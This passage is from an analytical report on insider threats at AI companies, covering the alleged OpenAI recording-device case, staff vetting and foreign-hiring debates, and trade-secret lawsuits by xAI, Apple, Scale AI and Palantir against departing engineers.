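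According to the indictment, Google's systems detected suspicious activity by one of the engineers in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then allegedly signed a statement that she had not shared Google's confidential information outside the company, much as Ding, four months later, signed one about deleting files. Prosecutors say her statement was false and that the group went on to take secrets from another employer. No verdict on the charges appears to have been reported.

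## The recording device at OpenAI: what hiring checks missed and what staff caught

Google took 19 months to discover Ding's copying, and did so only after a stranger's tip. OpenAI estimates that its own security staff found the hidden recorder in the Abdulrahman Alfozan case about two days after it was installed. But prosecutors have since said they found recordings of OpenAI conversations from throughout September 2026, so the recording may have gone on for weeks before anyone noticed. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the allegations.

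### The allegations

The main official account is the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the criminal complaint. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its software for AI agents. Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded it had been there since about September 28. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorised to enter it or join their meetings.

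The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room on nearly a dozen occasions in September. Because he worked there, that footage alone would prove little, and much of the case depends on what else he allegedly did.

Prosecutors say he used his wife's chatbot account from September 24 to 30 to ask about building, installing and encrypting audio recorders. They say he also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and the places where executives met. On October 5, a camera OpenAI had added after the discovery filmed him entering the room and looking behind the television. At about the same time, OpenAI staff opened a bag left unattended in another room and found his wallet, identification and a similar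 recorder. OpenAI told the Associated Press it had evidence that he planned to put more devices around the building.

OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not mention executives' conversations, which the recorder would have captured. Prosecutors later alleged, Moon reported in November, that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. The contents of those files are not public.

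### A single charge and a dispute over bail

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release. He pleaded not guilty to that single count on November 6, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng, and jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

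Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, so it matters that Alfozan had no right to attend the executives' meetings. Whether he took part may matter more for the other recordings. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, many of which included discussion of possible trade secrets. If he took part in some of these, recording them might not support the federal charge. It might still have broken California law, which requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded.

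Senior officials have described the case as a national security matter, and the Justice Department's counterintelligence section is helping to prosecute it, but the charge does not mention spying. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, found no allegation of a motive or of direction by a foreign government in the material released by mid-October. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, wrote in November that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. Both sides could be right about the recordings, since taping a discussion of a trade secret does not prove an intention to use it for anyone's benefit.

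The alleged links to Saudi Arabia have come up mainly in the dispute over bail. Alfozan had one-way tickets to fly there with his wife and baby son on October 12, three days after his arrest. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) describes WhatsApp messages in which, prosecutors say, a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him for a job on a planned AI project in the kingdom. In May 2026 the royal allegedly wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan agreed. A job offer could explain the one-way tickets without any spying, but it would also give an engineer a reason to take useful information with him.

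Prosecutors also say the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and son after his arrest, and that a Saudi military official rebooked them when the airline cancelled the flight. The defence replies that the official is the wife's brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and planned to return. The Saudi consulate offered to cover any bail the court set, which Judge Alex Tse compared to a "blank check". On October 19, Tse ordered Alfozan held, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

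Five weeks later Tse released him on a $1 million bond. Alfozan is responsible for half and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Tse was deciding whether he would turn up for trial, so the release is little evidence of whether he planted the recorder. It does mean that prosecutors had not persuaded the judge of a Saudi plot after six weeks of investigation.

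### What a hiring check could have found

A check of Alfozan's identity, degrees and past jobs would probably have found nothing wrong. Forlini (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that he graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016, worked at Meta for five years and earned a degree from the University of California, Berkeley in 2025. After Meta he joined a start-up, according to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). He had lived in the United States for more than a decade and reportedly held a green card.

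OpenAI has not said what checks it made on Alfozan before hiring him in 2025. It reportedly tightened its vetting that year, but it is not known whether he went through the stricter process. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent almost 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security that August, a month after Alfozan started.

A check that asked about foreign ties could have found more. A Saudi venture capital firm openly listed Alfozan as a partner, alongside a Saudi prince whom nobody has accused of wrongdoing. In September 2026, Alfozan said on an Arabic podcast that he and other Saudi engineers in Silicon Valley had formed a group to advise Saudi organisations, including the national social insurance agency. Prosecutors say he was in touch with the unnamed royal throughout 2025 and 2026, so some of the messages may predate his hiring. The job offer that worries prosecutors came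 after he was hired, so only a repeated check could have found it.

OpenAI may have known about the venture role and seen no harm in it. Ding hid his Chinese companies from Google, whereas anyone could look up some of Alfozan's ties. Deciding what they meant would have been harder, because many immigrants advise organisations in their home countries or invest there. If one employee in 1,000 would steal, and ties like these made someone ten times as likely to do it, 99 of every 100 employees with such ties would still be honest, so refusing to hire them would be wasteful. A company could reasonably ask them more questions and keep them off its most secret projects, but an engineer might still be able to enter an unlocked meeting room.

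### How OpenAI found the recorder

A team that searches OpenAI's offices for listening devices found the recorder during a sweep of the conference room, the company told Fortune. OpenAI reported it to the FBI. The company said it used its own AI models to understand the device and work out which employee had planted it. It has not explained how, and it has a commercial interest in making that claim.

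This is better evidence of good security than anything in the LLaMA or Google cases. Employees had complained for years that OpenAI was too lax, yet by 2026 it had a specialist team looking for a threat that many firms would not have considered. If OpenAI is right about the installation date, the team also found the recorder before its owner collected it.

The two-day interval is weaker evidence of how well the sweeps work in general, because it depends so much on luck. If a team searches a room once a week, a recorder planted on a random day stays there for three and a half days on average, and the team has a 29% chance of finding it within two. With monthly searches, the average is 15 days and the chance is about 7%. OpenAI has not said how often it searches or whether something prompted this search.

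The recordings on Alfozan's computer are the main reason to doubt the two-day figure. Some apparently date from early September, before he allegedly began asking a chatbot how to build a recorder, so he may have made them with another device. If prosecutors are right about them, OpenAI missed up to four weeks of recording. The sweep team can hardly be blamed for all of that, since an employee who records an ordinary meeting on a phone leaves no hidden device to find.

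Like the computer logs at Google, the cameras at OpenAI helped to identify a suspect once staff had a reason to look, but Alfozan's repeated visits to that part of the office do not seem to have raised an alarm beforehand. A camera inside the room would have made the installer easy to identify, although executives might not want one where they discuss secrets.

OpenAI described the device as sophisticated, with advanced encryption and a hard-to-detect way of sending out data. The circuit board in the FBI's photograph is branded Seeed Studio, a company that sells inexpensive electronics to hobbyists. OpenAI's description may still be accurate if most of the sophistication was in the software. A cheap board and a chatbot's advice suggest an amateur more than a trained intelligence officer, but intelligence services also recruit amateurs.

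The nine days between the discovery and the arrest are harder to assess. OpenAI said it restricted Alfozan's access to its systems and parts of its offices, put him on leave and took back his equipment, while agreeing the date of his dismissal with the FBI. He still got into the conference room on October 5. Forlini called this a continued breakdown in security, and it may have been. But OpenAI has not published the dates of the restrictions, and investigators may have been willing to let a camera film him looking for the recorder.

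If OpenAI had waited until after the dismissal to involve the FBI, its suspect might have fled the country. In December 2015 Twitter confronted Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer suspected of looking up the accounts of critics of the Saudi government, and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial. OpenAI involved the FBI before dismissing its suspect, and agents arrested him while he was still in the country.

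### Whether to restrict foreign staff

The arrest revived an old argument about how many foreigners American AI companies should employ. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of the argument. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire argued that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". In March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had already told a court that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the department's concerns about the company.

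Nationality does matter to some of the assumptions behind trusting an employee. A foreign government can threaten an employee's parents or withhold a passport. It can also offer refuge from American prosecution, as Saudi Arabia did for Alzabarah. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia.

American citizens steal secrets too. Chenguang Gong was a US citizen when he copied the missile-detection files. Ahmad Abouammo, another Twitter employee charged in the same case as Alzabarah, was also a US citizen. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a Saudi agent. A rule against foreign staff would not have excluded either man.

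Such a rule would also exclude far more honest people for each thief than a moderately good check would. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 2,000 are foreign nationals and five would steal. Even if each foreign national is three times as likely to steal as each citizen, excluding them all removes only 3.3 of the five thieves on average, along with about 600 honest people for each thief removed. The screening test in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 63 honest applicants for each thief it identified.

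American laboratories would find it hard to make up for that loss. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by the lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure overstates the effect of a citizens-only rule, because it includes people who have since become citizens and Americans who studied elsewhere. Still, the article also cites a finding that 38% of the researchers publishing at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. For many of them, the main alternative is a job in China.

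Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, makes a strategic case against exclusion, arguing that broad restrictions would shrink American research, send talented people elsewhere and speed up China's efforts to build its own capacity. Simon accepts tighter controls in sensitive fields with military uses. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team went further in April 2026, calling foreign staff a "national strategic asset" and asking for a faster route to citizenship. OpenAI has an interest in this view because it benefits from recruiting widely, but Luckey's company also has a stake, since it competes for engineers and does work that favours citizens.

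Anthropic has already faced a version of the restriction. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, and its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the controls on June 30. According to Khawam and Schnabel, officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at all American laboratories from the most advanced models but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

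Export rules of this kind would not have applied to Alfozan if he held a green card. They treat permanent residents much like citizens, so he could have kept his access to the models while colleagues on work visas lost theirs.

### Vetting people according to their access

Khawam and Schnabel would keep foreign staff and vet each person more deeply the more harm that person could do. They start from the plans that defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades to control which foreign employees see restricted technology. American export law treats showing such technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country, so a company has to know which employees can see it.

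Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people. Anyone who uses unreleased models, or tests whether those models can help with weapons or hacking, would also be asked about regular travel, continuing contacts with foreign officials and business ties abroad. These questions come partly from an arms-export rule under which nationality alone does not disqualify someone. The few people who could copy model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would need something close to a government security clearance, with repeated checks afterwards.

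The paper focuses mostly on foreign employees because export law does. Its reasoning applies equally to citizens, since a stolen model does the same damage whoever copies it. Applying the deeper checks to everyone with sensitive access would have covered people like Gong and would also reduce the risk of discrimination.

It is less clear that this system would have stopped the alleged recording. Alfozan's reported ties would have raised concerns if he had been asked the questions about business interests and official contacts, but he might not have been asked, because an engineer on a product team does not necessarily handle weights or test dangerous abilities. Planting a recorder requires entry to a room but no special access to computers, so a company that graded staff only by what they could do on its computer systems would overlook this risk. The grading would also have to cover people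 who can get near executives' meetings, such as cleaners and other contractors.

Some people's access would still depend on nationality. Export law has exceptions for citizens of some partner countries but none for Chinese citizens, who may need an individual licence. The government refuses to license some military information for them at all. Khawam and Schnabel suggest keeping those employees out of a few kinds of weapons testing but otherwise letting them work with the models.

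### What employers may ask

A private company that refused to employ any noncitizens would probably break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A weapons maker can therefore reserve some posts for citizens, but a chatbot developer cannot. Otherwise, an employer may prefer a citizen over a noncitizen only if the two are equally qualified. The Civil Rights Act separately forbids discrimination by national origin, including against visa holders, except in jobs where a federal security programme imposes its own requirements.

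Companies have got into trouble by reading export rules too broadly. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying, because the company had wrongly claimed that export law prevented it from hiring them. The department dropped the suit in 2025 under a new administration.

Employers can ask about many of the things that matter for security. The table gives the general position for a private company in California.

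| Subject | What the employer may do |
|---|---|
| Right to work and export status | Ask, but not use export rules as an excuse to reject people whom the law protects |
| Outside jobs and investments | Ask where they could conflict with the job |
| Contacts with foreign governments | Ask if the job justifies it; asking only people of certain origins invites a discrimination claim |
| Criminal convictions | Ask after making a conditional offer |
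| Credit history | Obtain a report, with notice, for jobs with access to trade secrets |
| Social media | Read public posts, but not demand passwords |
| Lie-detector test | Not require one |

Investigations by outside firms are more difficult. A California law on investigative reports requires the employer to tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the result. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it describes. But applicants have good reason to want a copy. A report may confuse them with someone with the same name, or treat an uncle's government job as a warning sign, and they need to see it to correct such mistakes.

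### Help from the government and from former spies

A presidential memorandum issued in early June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, and listed staff vetting as one possible form of help. Khawam and Schnabel think government vetting could get around the problem with investigative reports, because the government would keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. They also suggest that Congress override the state procedures for a small number of sensitive jobs.

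Government agencies can find things that no employer could, such as a contact's connection to a foreign intelligence service. But an employee whose access depends on a secret recommendation can do little to challenge a mistake, and a company that receives a warning will probably follow it even when the evidence is weak. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018, is a reason for caution. Several cases against academics collapsed, and the department ended it in 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias against people with ties to China. Government help with vetting would be fairer if employees could appeal to someone who had seen the evidence.

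*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own employees. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice the CIA's deputy director.

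These recruits know how foreign services approach people, so they are more likely to recognise an approach to a colleague. In its filing before its November share offering, Anthropic warned of applicants using false identities and of states and competitors pressuring employees. Better identity checks might stop the impostors, but Alfozan applied under his own name.

Former intelligence officers who spent their careers looking for foreign agents may also read too much into ordinary family ties abroad. Immigrant staff who feel watched may be less willing to report an odd approach from someone in their home country. After the arrest, OpenAI employees were already discussing whether the government would press the company to stop hiring foreigners.

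Some of the new measures do not depend on judging anyone's loyalty. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI has installed turnstiles and now separates private and public meeting rooms, with different entry rules for each. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Such barriers would have made the alleged recording harder for an engineer of any nationality. They would not stop an employee from recording a meeting he is allowed to attend, which may be how some of the September recordings were made.

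## Lawsuits over departing engineers: who is held to account?

Google and OpenAI both reported their suspects to the FBI. A company that loses files to a departing engineer can also sue, which doesn't require persuading a prosecutor to take the case or proving it beyond reasonable doubt. xAI, Scale AI, Palantir and Apple all sued between August 2025 and July 2026 over people who had left for a competitor. None of these suits is known to have reached trial, but judges have made early rulings in several of them. So far, those rulings have gone against the engineers more than against the companies that hired them.

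### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024, after finishing a doctorate at Stanford, and helped train Grok. The events xAI complains of took place over about five weeks in summer 2025. TechNadu's *Elon Musk’s xAI Files Lawsuit Against Former Engineer* dates the alleged copying to July 25, the day Li finished selling about $7 million in shares back to the company. Brittain's *Musk's xAI sues engineer for allegedly taking secrets to OpenAI* (2025) reports that he had recently accepted a job at OpenAI. He resigned three days after the sale. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports that on August 1 he signed an exit certificate that xAI calls false.

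xAI says that Li admitted the theft at a meeting on August 14. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) adds that the alleged admission was in writing, that a criminal lawyer was with him, and that it covered his attempts to hide what he had done. xAI says it then found more stolen material on his devices that he had not disclosed. It sued on August 28, asking for damages and an order to stop him moving to OpenAI.

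If xAI is right, Li took the files when dismissal could do him little harm, because he had sold his shares and had another job waiting. xAI knew about the sale because it bought the shares itself, but employees sell shares for many reasons, and few who do are about to steal anything.

How xAI found out is unclear, but it must have known by the August 14 meeting, 20 days after the alleged copying. Google took 19 months to discover what Ding had done. Neither xAI's exit certificate nor the statement Ding signed at Google protected the company. A person willing to steal files is usually willing to sign a false statement about them, although the signature may later help the company in court.

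The court granted xAI a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue before hearing all the evidence. According to *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the court found that xAI was likely to succeed in its trade-secret claim against Li. A trial could come out differently.

Li denies wrongdoing. His denial could be consistent with the alleged admission, since a person can admit copying files and still dispute that they were trade secrets, as Ding's lawyers did. xAI's suit was still open in June 2026, and no criminal charge against Li has become public.

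### Why xAI lost against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on September 24, 2025. It claimed that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" meant to obtain its secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). xAI said OpenAI had singled out Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, because they could reach valuable code, and had offered them large sums to take it. OpenAI says that Li never worked there.

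A new employer is liable for a secret only if it knew, or had reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly. Persuading an employee to break a duty of secrecy counts as improper, so a company that induces a theft is liable for acquiring what the thief brings. Employers are also generally liable for what their staff do in the course of their work, so OpenAI might be liable if one of its engineers built a product with stolen xAI code.

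OpenAI asked Judge Rita Lin to dismiss the case before any evidence had been gathered. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they make the claim plausible, which they do not if they fit lawful behaviour just as well.

Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, but allowed xAI to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI pointed to eight employees "who left for OpenAI at around the same time" rather than to misconduct by OpenAI. Eight people might leave together because a rival pays better or they dislike their manager, and California law protects their right to go.

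Lin wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," according to *Musk's xAI failed to allege OpenAI stole trade secrets, US judge says* (Miller, 2026). xAI had given no facts to show that OpenAI induced anyone to steal. A recruiter would clearly be inducing theft by asking a candidate for a particular file or offering a bonus for bringing source code. Offering a generous salary is not clear inducement, because companies also pay honest engineers generously.

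She also found no allegation that the former employees had used stolen secrets once they worked for OpenAI. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), she concluded that xAI had sued the wrong party, even if the alleged thefts were significant. An engineer who copies files in their last days at xAI is still xAI's employee, acting against xAI's interests, and OpenAI does not become responsible for the copying by hiring the engineer afterwards. To be responsible, OpenAI would need to have asked for the files, knowingly received them or benefited from their use.

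Sarah Tishler, a commercial litigator, stated the principle that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one" (Beck Reed Riden, *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*). The Ars Technica headline, *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026), slightly overstates the ruling. xAI did not have to prove its claims at that stage, but Judge Lin found that it had not described anything OpenAI did that would be unlawful if true.

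xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its case, did not get them, and filed a new complaint in March. This version concentrated on how OpenAI had recruited Li. Interviewers had asked about his past projects and tried to work out where he would fit best, and he had given a presentation. Lin called such steps "routine" parts of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Treating them as inducement, she wrote, could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work."

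The presentation could have mattered more, because a candidate can give away a secret by describing it. But GDN Online reported that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any of its secrets there. xAI also had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from any former employee, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. On June 15, Lin dismissed the case for good, saying another attempt would be futile.

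Some interview questions are still legally risky under her reasoning. Asking an engineer "What did you work on?" is ordinary, but asking for the exact mix of data that xAI used to train Grok would be an attempt to get a secret, and an employer that received the answer would have reason to know its source. xAI, however, was not present at the interviews. A company that suspects a rival of asking such questions usually needs the rival's records to prove it, and it normally cannot demand those records until its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

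### Apple's suit over Chang Liu

Apple had much better evidence of its staff's dealings with OpenAI, because some of them had left messages about those dealings on Apple's laptops. Apple sued on July 10, 2026. The secrets at issue concern consumer hardware such as phones, which OpenAI wants to start making, rather than AI models.

Chang Liu worked on iPhone electronics for eight years and left for OpenAI on January 22, 2026. Apple (2026) alleges in its complaint that he kept a work laptop, ignored requests to attend an exit interview, and told a colleague who still worked there, Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, "I still have another computer." Apple normally cuts off people's access to its shared files when they leave, but about 18 days after Liu left, he allegedly found that a fault in the login system still let him in and wrote to Peng that this was "so funny."

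Apple says he downloaded dozens of confidential files over the next several weeks, while designing hardware for OpenAI. They included a compilation of more than a thousand pages and a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its circuit boards. Apple also accuses him of telling Peng which secrets to study for her own interview at OpenAI and how to avoid attention from the security team. Peng joined OpenAI in April, and Apple has not sued her.

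A hiring check would not have helped with an engineer who had worked at Apple for eight years before the alleged theft. The relevant safeguard was Apple's exit procedure, which by Apple's own account failed both to recover the laptop and to revoke the engineer's access. Apple says that the same fault affected a few other people but that they do not seem to have taken anything.

According to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026), Apple found the bug while investigating internal messages, but has not said when. It had some suspicions by February, when it wrote to ask OpenAI what precautions it was taking. Apple says it never got an answer. If the complaint is accurate, a reply that month could have led OpenAI to question Liu while he was still downloading files.

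Unlike xAI's complaint, Apple's also describes acts by OpenAI itself. Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, allegedly used an Apple code name in interviews to ask about an unannounced product. Apple says he and others told candidates to bring "Actual parts" from work for "show and tell" sessions, and that one candidate was surprised anyone could take them from the office. Apple also claims OpenAI gave new recruits a confidential Apple document on exit checks and misled a supplier into carrying out a secret metal-finishing process for OpenAI's benefit.

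Asking a candidate for a secret component goes well beyond asking about their past work. If Apple can prove that OpenAI's managers did this, the requests would be strong evidence of inducement, and a senior executive's knowledge would be hard to separate from the company's. The number of employees who left is much weaker evidence. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School, quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), said that hiring hundreds of Apple employees was legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those employees had taken documents and OpenAI was using them.

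OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit and has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. Apple's technical expert concluded that Liu used a file containing an Apple trade secret in March 2026. The defendants' expert reported no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Both experts could be right, because Liu could have used the file without putting it into an AI platform.

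On October 13 Judge Edward Davila ordered the defendants to hand over copies of devices they had already collected, the guides OpenAI used for interviewing Apple candidates, and Liu's private messages with Peng. He also allowed Apple's lawyers to question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath. But he refused at this stage to give Apple all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He called "not entirely frivolous" the defendants' complaint that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files.

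Three days later Davila approved an agreement between the parties. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reports that the defendants promised not to use or disclose Apple's confidential information, to preserve evidence, and to let Apple's expert inspect devices and accounts that held it. Apple has since said the court ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). But OpenAI agreed to the order, and the court has not decided whether anyone took a trade secret.

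### Scale AI's and Palantir's suits

Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, sued its rival Mercor and a former Scale executive, Eugene Ling, on September 3, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports Scale's claim that Ling copied more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor, and met Mercor's chief executive before leaving Scale. Scale also says that he shared the documents with Mercor, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Mercor replied that Ling had told it about old files on his drive but that it had never opened them. It said it had offered six days earlier to have Ling destroy the files, according to a statement in TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*. Destroying them would also have removed evidence of who had seen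 them, so Scale had a reason not to accept straight away. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported.

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, had more success with its suit over Percepta, an AI company run by former Palantir executive Hirsh Jain. In October 2025 it sued two engineers who had joined him, Radha Jain and Joanna Cohen, accusing them of helping to launch a "copycat" competitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Says Top AI Engineers Stole Secrets for ‘Copycat’* (2025). Palantir added Hirsh Jain to the suit in December but did not sue Percepta. On February 18, 2026, a judge in Manhattan barred both Jains from recruiting Palantir's staff and barred Cohen from using its confidential information, but refused to stop any of the three from working at Percepta.

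The ruling in *Palantir Technologies, Inc. v. Radha Jain, et al* is unusually informative because the judge, Paul Oetken, had sworn testimony and documents from both sides. He found that Cohen sent herself several company documents on the day she resigned, saved them to her phone and deleted them from her laptop. Around that time she opened 62 documents in a sales library, more than in the previous four months combined, and photographed part of her screen. She said she had done this for work but could not explain how she had used the documents. But Oetken found no evidence that Percepta or the investment firm behind it had any Palantir material.

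He also thought the engineers' non-compete agreements were probably unenforceable, even though New York law allows reasonable ones. The agreements barred them for a year from doing their old work at any "similar" company, and Palantir's representative could not think of an industry where Palantir had no customers. When Oetken asked which jobs at Percepta the agreements would permit, the only ones Palantir could name were janitor and chief operating officer.

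### How quickly the companies noticed, and what they won

The table compares the suits as of early December 2026. It leaves out Scale's suit because the date of the alleged copying is not public. Where the discovery date is unknown, it gives the longest time discovery could have taken.

| Suit | Days from first alleged copying to discovery | How the company found out | Remedy sought | Remedy obtained |
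|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI against Li | At most 20 | Unclear | Damages; a block on the OpenAI job | Temporary restraining order |
| xAI against OpenAI | At most 20 for Li's files | Unclear | Damages and an injunction | None |
| Apple against Liu, Tan and OpenAI | At most 151 | Messages on its own laptops | Damages and an injunction | Agreed ban on use; inspection of devices |
| Palantir against Cohen and the Jains | 0 | Automatic alert | Bans on competing, recruiting and using its information | Bans on recruiting and on using its information; return of files |

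These companies noticed much sooner than Google did, but the comparison overstates how well they detect theft. A company can sue only over a theft it has discovered, and it is prompted to look when an employee leaves, not when one copies files and stays for years.

Palantir's alert went off when Cohen sent herself the documents. No other case here was detected faster, yet she worked at Palantir for another eight days and joined Percepta on March 17, 2025. Palantir sued 248 days after the alert, and Cohen returned the material only after that, under a court order. The defendants argued that the delay showed Palantir was not really worried. Oetken disagreed, because Percepta did not announce itself publicly until October 2025 and Palantir had known little about its business before then. That excuses the delay in suing over the competition, but Palantir could have asked in February for the documents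 to be returned without knowing anything about Percepta.

Li, Liu and Cohen all allegedly acted around the time they left, and none is accused of joining with a plan to steal. A second check when someone resigns would therefore be more useful here than a stricter one at hiring. A company could compare the files the person opened in the past month with their usual activity, collect every device and confirm their access no longer works. Cohen's 62 documents would have stood out in that comparison. The check would miss people who copied files gradually or resigned long afterwards, and it would flag some who were only tidying up unfinished work.

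### What a civil suit can and cannot do

A court can order people to return files and let an expert search their devices for copies, but recovery is rarely certain. xAI says it found material that Li had not disclosed even after his alleged admission. Oetken kept an order against Cohen in place partly because more Palantir documents might turn up on other devices or at Percepta.

Delaying an engineer's work for a new employer may be worth more to the former employer than anything it recovers. Under an agreement with Palantir, Cohen and Radha Jain did no work for Percepta from November 3, 2025, until Oetken ruled 107 days later. If a secret loses half its value every six months as other researchers discover the same thing, a delay of that length would remove about a third of its value to the new employer. Li never started at OpenAI, although it is unclear how much xAI's restraining order contributed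 to that.

A suit can also deter departing engineers, whom the old employer can no longer threaten with dismissal. In the earlier example, an engineer with nothing left to lose at the company faced an expected loss of only $100,000, from a 10% chance of detection followed by a one-in-four chance of prison. If a suit would also cost the engineer a new job worth $3 million, the expected loss rises to $400,000, the same as for an engineer who had meant to stay. Damages could raise it further. Federal law lets a court add up to twice the proven loss for willful and malicious theft, and an engineer who has just sold $7 million in shares could pay a substantial award. But a suit does little to deter someone who is moving abroad.

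A court can't make people forget what they have learned. If Li had described Grok's training to OpenAI's engineers, they would still have known the most useful part after his files were deleted. A judge could forbid OpenAI to use that knowledge, but it would be hard to tell whether a later decision came from xAI's secret or from the engineers' own experiments.

That difficulty also protects the new employer. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that Lin dismissed xAI's case before the court had to consider how xAI would prove that OpenAI had used anything. Nobody can tell from a finished model's weights which data its developer chose or which experiments it skipped. Two laboratories may also develop the same method independently. Proof would probably have to come from the rival's code, messages and experiment records. Apple may find it easier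 to prove use, since it can take a phone apart, examine the finish on the metal and question the supplier who applied it.

A rival that avoids asking for secrets and doesn't look closely at what its new engineers know is therefore fairly safe from a suit, even if it benefits from a theft. Lin's rule makes sense because holding employers responsible for thefts they knew nothing about would make it risky to hire anyone from a competitor. But under this rule the engineer bears most of the legal risk, while the new employer may get most of the gain. Apple's suit could shift some of that risk to OpenAI if Apple can prove its claims about the interviews.

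### Suits as weapons against competitors

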